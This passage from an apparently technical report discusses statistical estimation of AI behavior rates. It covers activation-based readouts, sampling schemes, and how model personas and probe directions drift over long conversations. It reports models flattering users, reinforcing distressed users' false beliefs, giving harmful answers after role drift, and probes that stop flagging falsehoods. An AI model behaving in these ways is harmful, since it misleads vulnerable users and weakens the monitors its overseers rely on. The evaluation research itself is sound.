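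*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that results departed noticeably from its formulas with fewer than 20 labels. For a behavior with a rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 rollouts contain about one positive, which is too few to fit $\lambda$ or compute a normal confidence interval. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these estimators, notes that such an interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If an operator keeps adding rollouts until the interval looks narrow enough, its stated coverage is no longer guaranteed.

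### How many contexts to sample

The saving of $\rho^2$ ignores the cost of running the readout on the whole pool. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include it. Let $M$ be the forecast's mean squared error against single verdicts and $V = R(1-R)$ their variance. With $\lambda = 1$, the best share of contexts to sample is

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

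If a prefill takes 1% as much compute as a rollout and a calibrated readout explains 40% of the variance, the best share of contexts to sample is 12%. For the same compute, the estimate's variance is then about 30% lower than with plain sampling, which also requires prefills. If a prefill takes 10% as much compute as a rollout, the best share is 39% and the estimate's variance is only 14% lower. At that 10% ratio, a readout that explains less than 9% of the variance isn't worth using, and the operator should sample every context.

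*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing a budget between cheap scores and expensive labels. Under this rule, more labels should be collected when one calibration serves many systems, because the systems share the labeling cost. For a readout, this helps only if the same calibration holds for all the configurations.

### Sampling more where the readout is uncertain

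A rollout from a context with a rate near zero usually confirms what the forecast already indicated. The operator can therefore sample uncertain contexts more often, as long as the estimate is weighted to compensate. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of sampling context $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 for sampled contexts and 0 for the others, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

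A context with a 1-in-20 chance of selection gets a weight of 20 if it is selected, since it represents 20 such contexts. The estimate is unbiased if every selection probability $\pi_i$ is known and above zero, and if neither the forecasts nor the selection probabilities depend on the verdicts they are applied to.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best sampling probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the forecast's error, up to a maximum of 1. For a calibrated readout, that size is $\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$. If no forecast exceeds 0.5, the contexts with the highest forecasts are the most uncertain. For example, a context with a forecast of 0.5 should be sampled about five times as often as one with a forecast of 0.01.

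In the example with rates of 0.5% and 48%, this rule assigns 361 of 1,000 rollouts to the low-rate contexts and 639 to the high-rate ones, although the latter make up only a fifth of the pool. The standard error falls to 0.0049, so the 1,000 rollouts give as precise an estimate as about 3,700 from contexts drawn at random, compared with 1,670 when the rollouts are spread evenly across contexts. This assumes that the readout separates the two groups perfectly. If the low-rate contexts actually had a rate of 5%, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance would be 14% higher than with an even spread.

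Overconfident forecasts can do more damage than that. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such rules on three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. Allocating labels by predicted uncertainty reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores for one group of answers were close to 1, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the scores artificially more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

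Liu and colleagues recommend a simpler starting point. The operator sorts contexts into ten bins by forecast, samples each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the bins' observed rates, weighted by size. This uses only the order of the forecasts, so they don't need to be calibrated. In tests on preferences, this method lowered the squared error by 7% to 38%. Adding the best linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% across all their datasets, because the bins had already captured most of the information in the forecasts.

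If the operator samples unevenly, a minimum sampling probability limits the damage from overconfidence. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, recommend as a default that every question have at least 5% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so that no verdict can count for more than 20 times its normal weight.

The estimate can be biased if no outputs are sampled from the cases where the probe is confident. Ashok and May stop the computation in those cases and generate an answer only in the rest. This saves computation on individual requests but leaves the probe's confident errors unchecked. In one test of whether the model would abstain from answering, the probe was confident in about 15% of cases and right in more than 90% of those. If all its errors went in the same direction, the estimated abstention rate could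 be off by up to 1.5 percentage points. Sampling a small share of the confident cases would correct this bias.

### Measured savings

Most tests of these estimators use an automatic judge to reduce the number of human labels. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of chatbots this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a small model to predict the verdicts of a larger one. They got their 60% saving when they could set the sampling rule from earlier comparisons of other chatbots, but the gains were smaller when they had to label 200 examples first.

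Wu and colleagues used the results of about 2,200 older models to predict which benchmark questions a new model would answer correctly, and they needed no judge. Their figures don't include the extra queries used for tuning.

In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a few rollouts on every task in a benchmark, then gave more of the remaining rollouts to the tasks whose outcomes seemed most variable. They did not use a judge or earlier models.

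| Study | Source of the forecast | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Judge that reads the answers | 12.2% of human labels, or 24.8% with a fine-tuned judge |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Small model that reads the answers | About 60% of the budget at an RMSE of 0.05 |
| *Causal Judge Evaluation* | Judge calibrated on labels for 5% of the data | 14 times cheaper than labeling everything, with 94% accuracy in ranking systems |
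| Wu and colleagues | Other models' results on the same questions | 4 to 5 times fewer questions, but at most 1.32 times fewer on a benchmark with no earlier results |
| Shen and colleagues | A few rollouts on every task | 12.8% to 33.6% lower variance |

The first three forecasts come from models that had read the answers, so a prompt-time readout can't match them when answers to the same prompt vary. The large saving Wu and colleagues report is consistent with the earlier finding that other models' measured behavior is a strong predictor. An operator with records from similar configurations might get much of the benefit without reading activations.

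Shen and colleagues would have reduced the variance by about 60% if they had known each task's true success rate in advance. Their method achieved less, partly because it uses rollouts to find out which tasks are variable. A readout could provide that information from a prefill. Waiting for the first rollouts also takes time. Their method took longer than uniform sampling of about the same precision with an average of 8 rollouts per task, but was faster with 16 or more. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a surrogate model to choose questions instead, and reports its largest gains at small budgets.

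*Where to Spend Rollouts* uses a probe on the last prompt token to allocate rollouts, but for training a model rather than evaluating it. One version regularly refits the probe on outcomes from the ten most recent rounds of generation, because the model's weights keep changing. An operator who often updates a model could likewise refit a probe on the rollouts from each evaluation, as long as each new forecast is finalized before the verdicts used to correct it arrive.

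## Whether a prompt-time reading holds over a long conversation

So far, every estimate has been for a single reply to a given context. But a chatbot conversation can last fifty turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a coding agent may take thousands of steps in one session. A *static readout* reads the activations only once, at prompt time. Its forecast stays the same throughout the conversation because later text doesn't affect the activations over the system prompt, even though the model's behavior can change. Researchers call a change in a model's behavior or activations during a conversation *drift*.

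A static readout can go stale in three ways:

- Users send messages that the forecast could not take into account.
- The model's state moves, so the activations before the twentieth reply lie elsewhere along a trait direction than those at the end of the system prompt.
- The direction changes meaning, so the same score goes with one behavior rate early in the conversation and a different rate later.

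A new reading before each reply reflects the latest messages and the model's current state. It can still mislead if the direction being measured no longer represents the same thing.

### Messages that nobody has written yet

Let $c_t$ be the context just before reply $t$. The configuration rate at turn $t$ is

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\left[r(c_t)\right]$$

where the average runs over users and over the model's own earlier replies. A static readout could forecast $R_t$ correctly if it learned from rollouts at turn $t$. But it gives the same forecast for all conversations that share a system prompt, so its mean squared error for individual conversations is at least the variance of $r(c_t)$ among them.

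Suppose that by turn 20, one in ten conversations with a companion chatbot has turned to the user's distress. Suppose also that the chatbot reinforces a false belief in 30% of its replies in those conversations and 1% of its replies in the rest. The configuration rate at turn 20 is then 3.9%. A static forecast of 3.9% is right for the configuration as a whole, but it is nearly eight times too low for the distressed users and about four times too high for everyone else.

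The content of a user's messages can affect a model's accuracy more than the length of the conversation. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku math questions, then challenged each answer five times while rewording the question. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 71.5% at its lowest when the challenge was "Are you sure?", and from 80.4% to 50.0% when it was "You are wrong". In a control experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeating a question nine times without a challenge changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Both models are old, but no reading taken before the first challenge could have shown which challenge the user would make.

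A forecast for a long conversation also has to specify whether its probability is per reply or per conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of showing the behavior, 39% of 50-turn conversations will contain it at least once. If the behavior instead occurs in half the replies of one conversation in fifty and never in the others, the rate per reply is still 1%, but only 2% of conversations contain it.

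### Movement along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* provides the most detailed measurements of how a model's state moves. It studies a single direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. The method is the same as for trait directions, but with roles in place of traits. The target model gave 1,200 answers in each of 275 roles, such as researcher or ghost, and another 1,200 as its default persona. The axis runs from the average activation for the roles to the average for the default answers, so a high projection onto it means that the model is close to its default persona. The target models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

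The drift measurements came from conversations in which other language models played the user. There were 100 conversations, with up to 15 turns each, in each of four categories: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. The target models stayed in the assistant range with only slight drift in coding and writing conversations, but moved far toward the other end in therapy and philosophy conversations. All three target models showed this pattern, regardless of which of the three other models played the user.

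The targets had no system prompt in these conversations, so a static readout could not have distinguished a coding conversation from a philosophical one, though a fresh reading after a few turns could have. However, the published trajectories are averages over many conversations, so they don't show how well a reading at turn 3 predicts the same conversation's position at turn 15.

The researchers also tested what predicts movement along the axis, using text embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the next reply. The $R^2$ was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position itself, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

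The two figures don't quite establish that. If only the latest message mattered and successive messages were unrelated, the embeddings should explain about half as much of the change as of the position, or 0.27 to 0.38. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that successive messages resemble each other, as they would in a conversation that stays on one topic. The embedding of one message may then also reflect the conversation so far, and the regression can't separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of earlier ones. In either case, the best predictor of the next position is text that hasn't been written at prompt time, and once it has been written, a predictor that sees only the text already does well.

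A model's position on the axis is only loosely related to how it behaves next. In a two-turn experiment, the first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful. The experiment paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The model's position in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which means position explained 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The role itself mattered a great deal. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers.

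This makes the axis more useful for recognizing safe states than for estimating rates in other states. The correlation also covers only one step and uses activations from a finished first reply. A reading at the end of the system prompt would be based on less information and would have to predict much further ahead.

### Drift in what models write

In an early behavioral study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with instructions talk to each other. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention decay, in which the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. The system prompt's activations stay in the cache but have less influence on what the model writes.

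Newer models vary widely in how much they drift. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in recordings of real coding sessions. At chosen points in a session, a program copies the context, adds an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and samples an answer. It then discards the copy so that the question can't affect later measurements. A judge model scores from 0 to 3 how closely the answer keeps to an AI assistant's usual manner. The drift score is the difference between this score and the one the same model gets after meaningless filler text of equal length, which separates the effect of the session's content from that of its length.

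The main comparison measured 23 models at 12 points in a single session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The score fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no change beyond noise and Command R7B's score rose slightly. Neither the model family nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the drift. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly at all. An operator therefore can't assume that a readout will stay valid for as long on one model as it did on another.

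When a session gets too long, agent software replaces much of the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. This removes most of the text that caused the drift, but across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the drift score changed by only $-0.03$ on average, which is negligible under the limit Ding and colleagues had set in advance. The summary evidently preserves enough of the session to maintain the drift.

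These scores have three limitations. Over the whole collection of sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about its sign, though they agreed better about which models drift more. All the models in the 23-model comparison read a transcript that Claude had produced, so the results don't show how far each would drift over a session of its own. Most of the questions concern tone and stated preferences, such as liking Python, and a change in these doesn't necessarily mean a model is more likely to deceive anyone. However, several models did write much longer answers after a real session, and four Anthropic models more often broke a simple formatting rule.

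Operators can reduce drift by repeating instructions. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Reinserting the full persona description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method reduced it by 87%, using another model to compare recent behavior with the target and write a specific correction. Reminders triggered by measured drift did no better than reminders on a fixed schedule, so a monitor may be more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to correct it. Scheduled reminders become part of the configuration, so forecasts for later turns need training data that includes them.

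### Whether drift keeps growing

Several studies suggest that drift levels off in long conversations. If it grew without limit, a prompt-time readout would be of little use for them. *Drift No More?* (2025) followed models through rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and found that their divergence from a reference settled at a finite level. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the divergence. In the coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found drift by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and a slight decline in drift after that. Measurements at finer intervals showed that some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

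He and colleagues used a simple model that behaves this way. Let $a_t$ be the share of correct answers at turn $t$, $p$ the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and $q$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. Then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-p)\,a_t + q\,(1-a_t), \qquad a_\infty = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

The distance between accuracy and its long-run value $a_\infty$ is multiplied by $1-p-q$ each turn. With $p = 0.06$, $q = 0.09$ and a starting accuracy of 0.80, accuracy falls to 0.64 after ten turns and eventually to 0.60. On held-out questions, the equation's prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same equation would work for a behavior such as flattery if $p$ and $q$ stay constant. Every follow-up message in this experiment was the same, so they probably won't stay constant in a conversation where the user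 changes the subject.

Conversations between models also tend to settle. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and tracked the text embeddings of the replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward a region of the embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call such regions *attractors*, a term from dynamical systems theory. The regions were broad, but the distance from each to its nearest neighbor was greater than its own spread. Assigning neutral roles instead of opposing sides produced the same kind of pattern.

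An attractor would make late behavior easier to forecast in one respect, because the starting point would matter less. The model's typical behavior at turn 20 in other conversations might then be a better forecast than anything read from the system prompt. But in debates between different models, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Ko and Geiping did not study human partners, so it is unclear whether a model talking to a person would settle the same way.

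### When the direction changes meaning

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a direction fitted in an earlier context can mislead in a later one. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model many yes/no questions, each once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to tell factual answers from false ones.

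If $\phi(q,a)$ is the regression's score (before conversion into a probability) for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and false answers to question $i$, then the *margin score* is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Suppose a probe scores the factual answer to a question 3 and the false answer $-2$, a margin of 5. If a conversation changes these scores to $-1$ and 2, the margin becomes $-3$, and the probe labels the false answer as factual.

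A short "opposite day" prompt with two examples of reversed answers was enough to cause such a reversal. Gemma followed the prompt, its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The probe had probably learned to recognize the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to separate true from false in both settings. They used this new probe in the later experiments.

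They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. For questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed as well:

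| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (after either conversation) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A version of the consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect. When a script had two AIs argue over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had a much weaker effect, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results as role-playing rather than as changes in what the model knows. They also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects on answers at different points in a conversation.

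### What the reversal implies for trait readouts

These experiments don't show that a sycophancy direction reverses after twenty turns of ordinary chat. They cover two concepts and a few conversations, some chosen because they were extreme. The researchers also read the activations after an answer had been supplied, whereas a forecast uses activations from before the answer. Because the results for general questions were stable, it seems more likely that particular claims moved from one side of the direction to the other than that the whole direction rotated.

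A probe can fail as a truth detector and still predict behavior. After the chakra conversation, the model asserted false claims and the probe scored them as factual. The probe would have missed these falsehoods, but it might still have predicted well which answer the model would give. A trait readout therefore remains useful for forecasting if a given score still corresponds to the same rate of judged behavior later in the conversation.

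The rate at turn $t$ depends on both the scores and what they mean:

$$R_t = \sum_s P(s \mid t)\; P(\text{behavior} \mid s, t)$$

Movement changes the first factor, the share of contexts with each score, while a change of meaning changes the second, the behavior rate at each score. Suppose that at turn 1, 80% of contexts have a low score and a behavior rate of 0.02, and 20% have a high score and a rate of 0.20. The overall rate is 0.056. If half of the contexts have a high score by turn 20, the overall rate roughly doubles to 0.11, and fresh readings will show the increase. But the overall rate also rises to 0.11 if the scores stay the same and the rate among low-scoring contexts rises to 0.09. Fresh readings would not show this increase, so an operator would have to sample and judge replies from late contexts to find it.

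*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tests probes in a setting closer to ordinary use. The researchers trained probes to recognize questions that lack the information needed to answer them. On single questions of the kind they were trained on, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then applied the probes unchanged to 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement of a task per turn. In the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best, AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank complete requests as more lacking in information than incomplete ones. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes also indicated that the user had given enough information one or two turns before the user had done so.

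Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, so the activations did contain the information. In these conversations, the direction that separated complete from incomplete requests was 57 to 81 degrees away from the directions for single questions. This doesn't prove that one representation changed its meaning over time, because a math problem with a missing number may differ from an unfinished conversation. Either way, a probe trained on first turns doesn't work on later ones. All of these probes detect a property of the text, and nobody has repeated the test with probes that forecast behavior.

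### Repeating and retraining the reading

In deployment, repeating the reading at every turn adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway and a linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications. But each reading covers only the next reply, as do the answer forecasts by He and Jiralerspong. To forecast behavior at turn 50 before launch, an operator needs stored or simulated conversations that reach that turn.

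He et al. trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B to predict at each turn whether the model would change its answer at the next. The probes scored about 0.89 (guessing gives 0.50) when the follow-up was "Think again". They scored only 0.51 to 0.58 when it was "You are wrong", the kind of pressure that most often makes models change their answers.

An operator who refreshes a probe should train it on contexts from the turns where it will be used. The experiments on incomplete requests support this, but a classifier that counted words in the user's messages did as well as the retrained probes. *DIAL* (2026), a method for steering models toward a requested concept, offers indirect support. When *DIAL* was trained on single replies, its effect weakened over a ten-turn conversation to an overall score of 0.75. The score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 after training in which half of the requests followed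 earlier turns.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalize well to long ones, and training on long inputs to get similar results cost over ten times as much. Part of the difficulty is that averaging dilutes high scores. If 100 tokens in a 10,000-token conversation score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which helped with long inputs. But a maximum cannot fall as a conversation grows, so a fixed threshold may produce more false alarms in longer conversations. They say their work does not fully solve multi-turn conversations.

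An operator who can't refresh the reading can attach a turn limit to the forecast. The operator compares the forecast with sampled rates at several turns and sets the limit at the last turn where they agree closely enough. Suppose the forecast is 0.05, the sampled rates at turns 1, 5 and 20 are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11, and the operator tolerates an error of up to 50%. The forecast is usable through turn 5 and needs more testing between turns 5 and 20. Detecting an increase from 0.05 to 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 180 conversations. The limit should also depend on the subject, since models barely drifted in coding conversations but drifted far in therapy-like ones.

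### Sampling whole conversations

Counting has the same weakness as a static readout if the sample contains only first replies. A thousand rollouts at turn 1 give a precise estimate of $R_1$, but the confidence interval does not apply to $R_{20}$. This is simpler to fix than it is for a readout, because the operator can continue the conversations to turn 20 and count again.

Sampling late in a conversation takes much more generation. A fresh reply at turn 20 requires 19 earlier replies and 20 user messages. A static forecast as accurate as six sampled conversations would save six replies at turn 1 and 300 at turn 50, if it were still that accurate at turn 50. The extra generation also changes how best to sample. At turn 1, sampling one reply per context is usually best. At turn 20, each context takes at least 19 replies to build. If the behavior's rates across contexts are spread evenly between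 0 and 1, the square-root rule for such contexts gives about six final replies per conversation.

Stored conversations require less sampling, because the operator can replay both sides and generate only the next reply, as in OpenAI's simulated deployment. The earlier replies then come from a different model or configuration. This may matter, although replayed and newly written conversations had similar effects on Gemma's activations. Replaying only the user's side is riskier because, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out, a stored "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the new model asked a different question.

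The alternative is to have a language model play the user, but simulated users introduce their own errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people, gave all their information at once, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

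The direction of the error varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulations matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. No single correction factor could fix such errors. Both studies measured task success. The error may be larger for sycophancy, because a simulated user who rarely objects will seldom apply the pressure that makes a model give in.

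Simulated users can drift as well. In long conversations between two models, one may begin to copy the other's language and opinions, which researchers call echoing. A tester might then blame the target model for a change that began with the simulated user. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed how each model receives the conversation history. Their program records who wrote each message and, before each model's turn, labels every message as that model's own or its partner's. This substantially reduced drift in the simulated users, and human reviewers found no remaining echoing.

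### A direct test

A direct test of how long a prompt-time reading stays accurate would score it against other methods at turns 1, 5, 20 and 50. A reasonable version would use 20 system prompts held out from training and 250 conversations under each, enough to score forecasts as accurate as sampling up to 25 rollouts. The conversations would contain 250,000 replies, but a judge would only have to label the 20,000 at those four turns.

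The test would compare the following forecasts of each system prompt's rate:

- a static readout trained on turn-1 rates
- a static readout trained separately for each of the four turns
- a refreshed readout that still uses the direction from turn 1, averaged over conversations
- a refreshed readout retrained at each turn
- a text classifier with the same training data as each readout
- the counts from 5, 10 and 25 conversations, and the turn-1 count carried forward unchanged.

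At least two different models should play the users, and a smaller set of conversations with real people should serve as a check. The pattern of errors at turns 20 and 50 would help separate the causes:

| Result at late turns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Static readout works only if trained for that turn | Rates change in a way that the system prompt predicts |
| Refreshed readout works with the old direction, static readouts fail | New messages moved the model's state, and the direction kept its meaning |
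| Refreshed readout works only after retraining | The direction changed meaning |
| Text classifier does as well as the best readout | Activations add nothing to the text |

No study appears to have run this test. He and colleagues come closest. They made forecasts from one turn to the next, but they used one small model, recorded single answer changes instead of rates, and had no static readout for comparison. Kamiński and colleagues compared old and retrained probes turn by turn, but the probes measured a property of the user's request, not the model's behavior. *The Assistant Axis* relates a reading to sampled rates of harm on the next turn, in a two-turn experiment. The closest match in length is *From Drift to Snap*, in which a student tracked the activations of Llama-3.1-70B over 50-turn dialogues. It covers one model and few conversations, and its author presents the findings as hypotheses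 to test.
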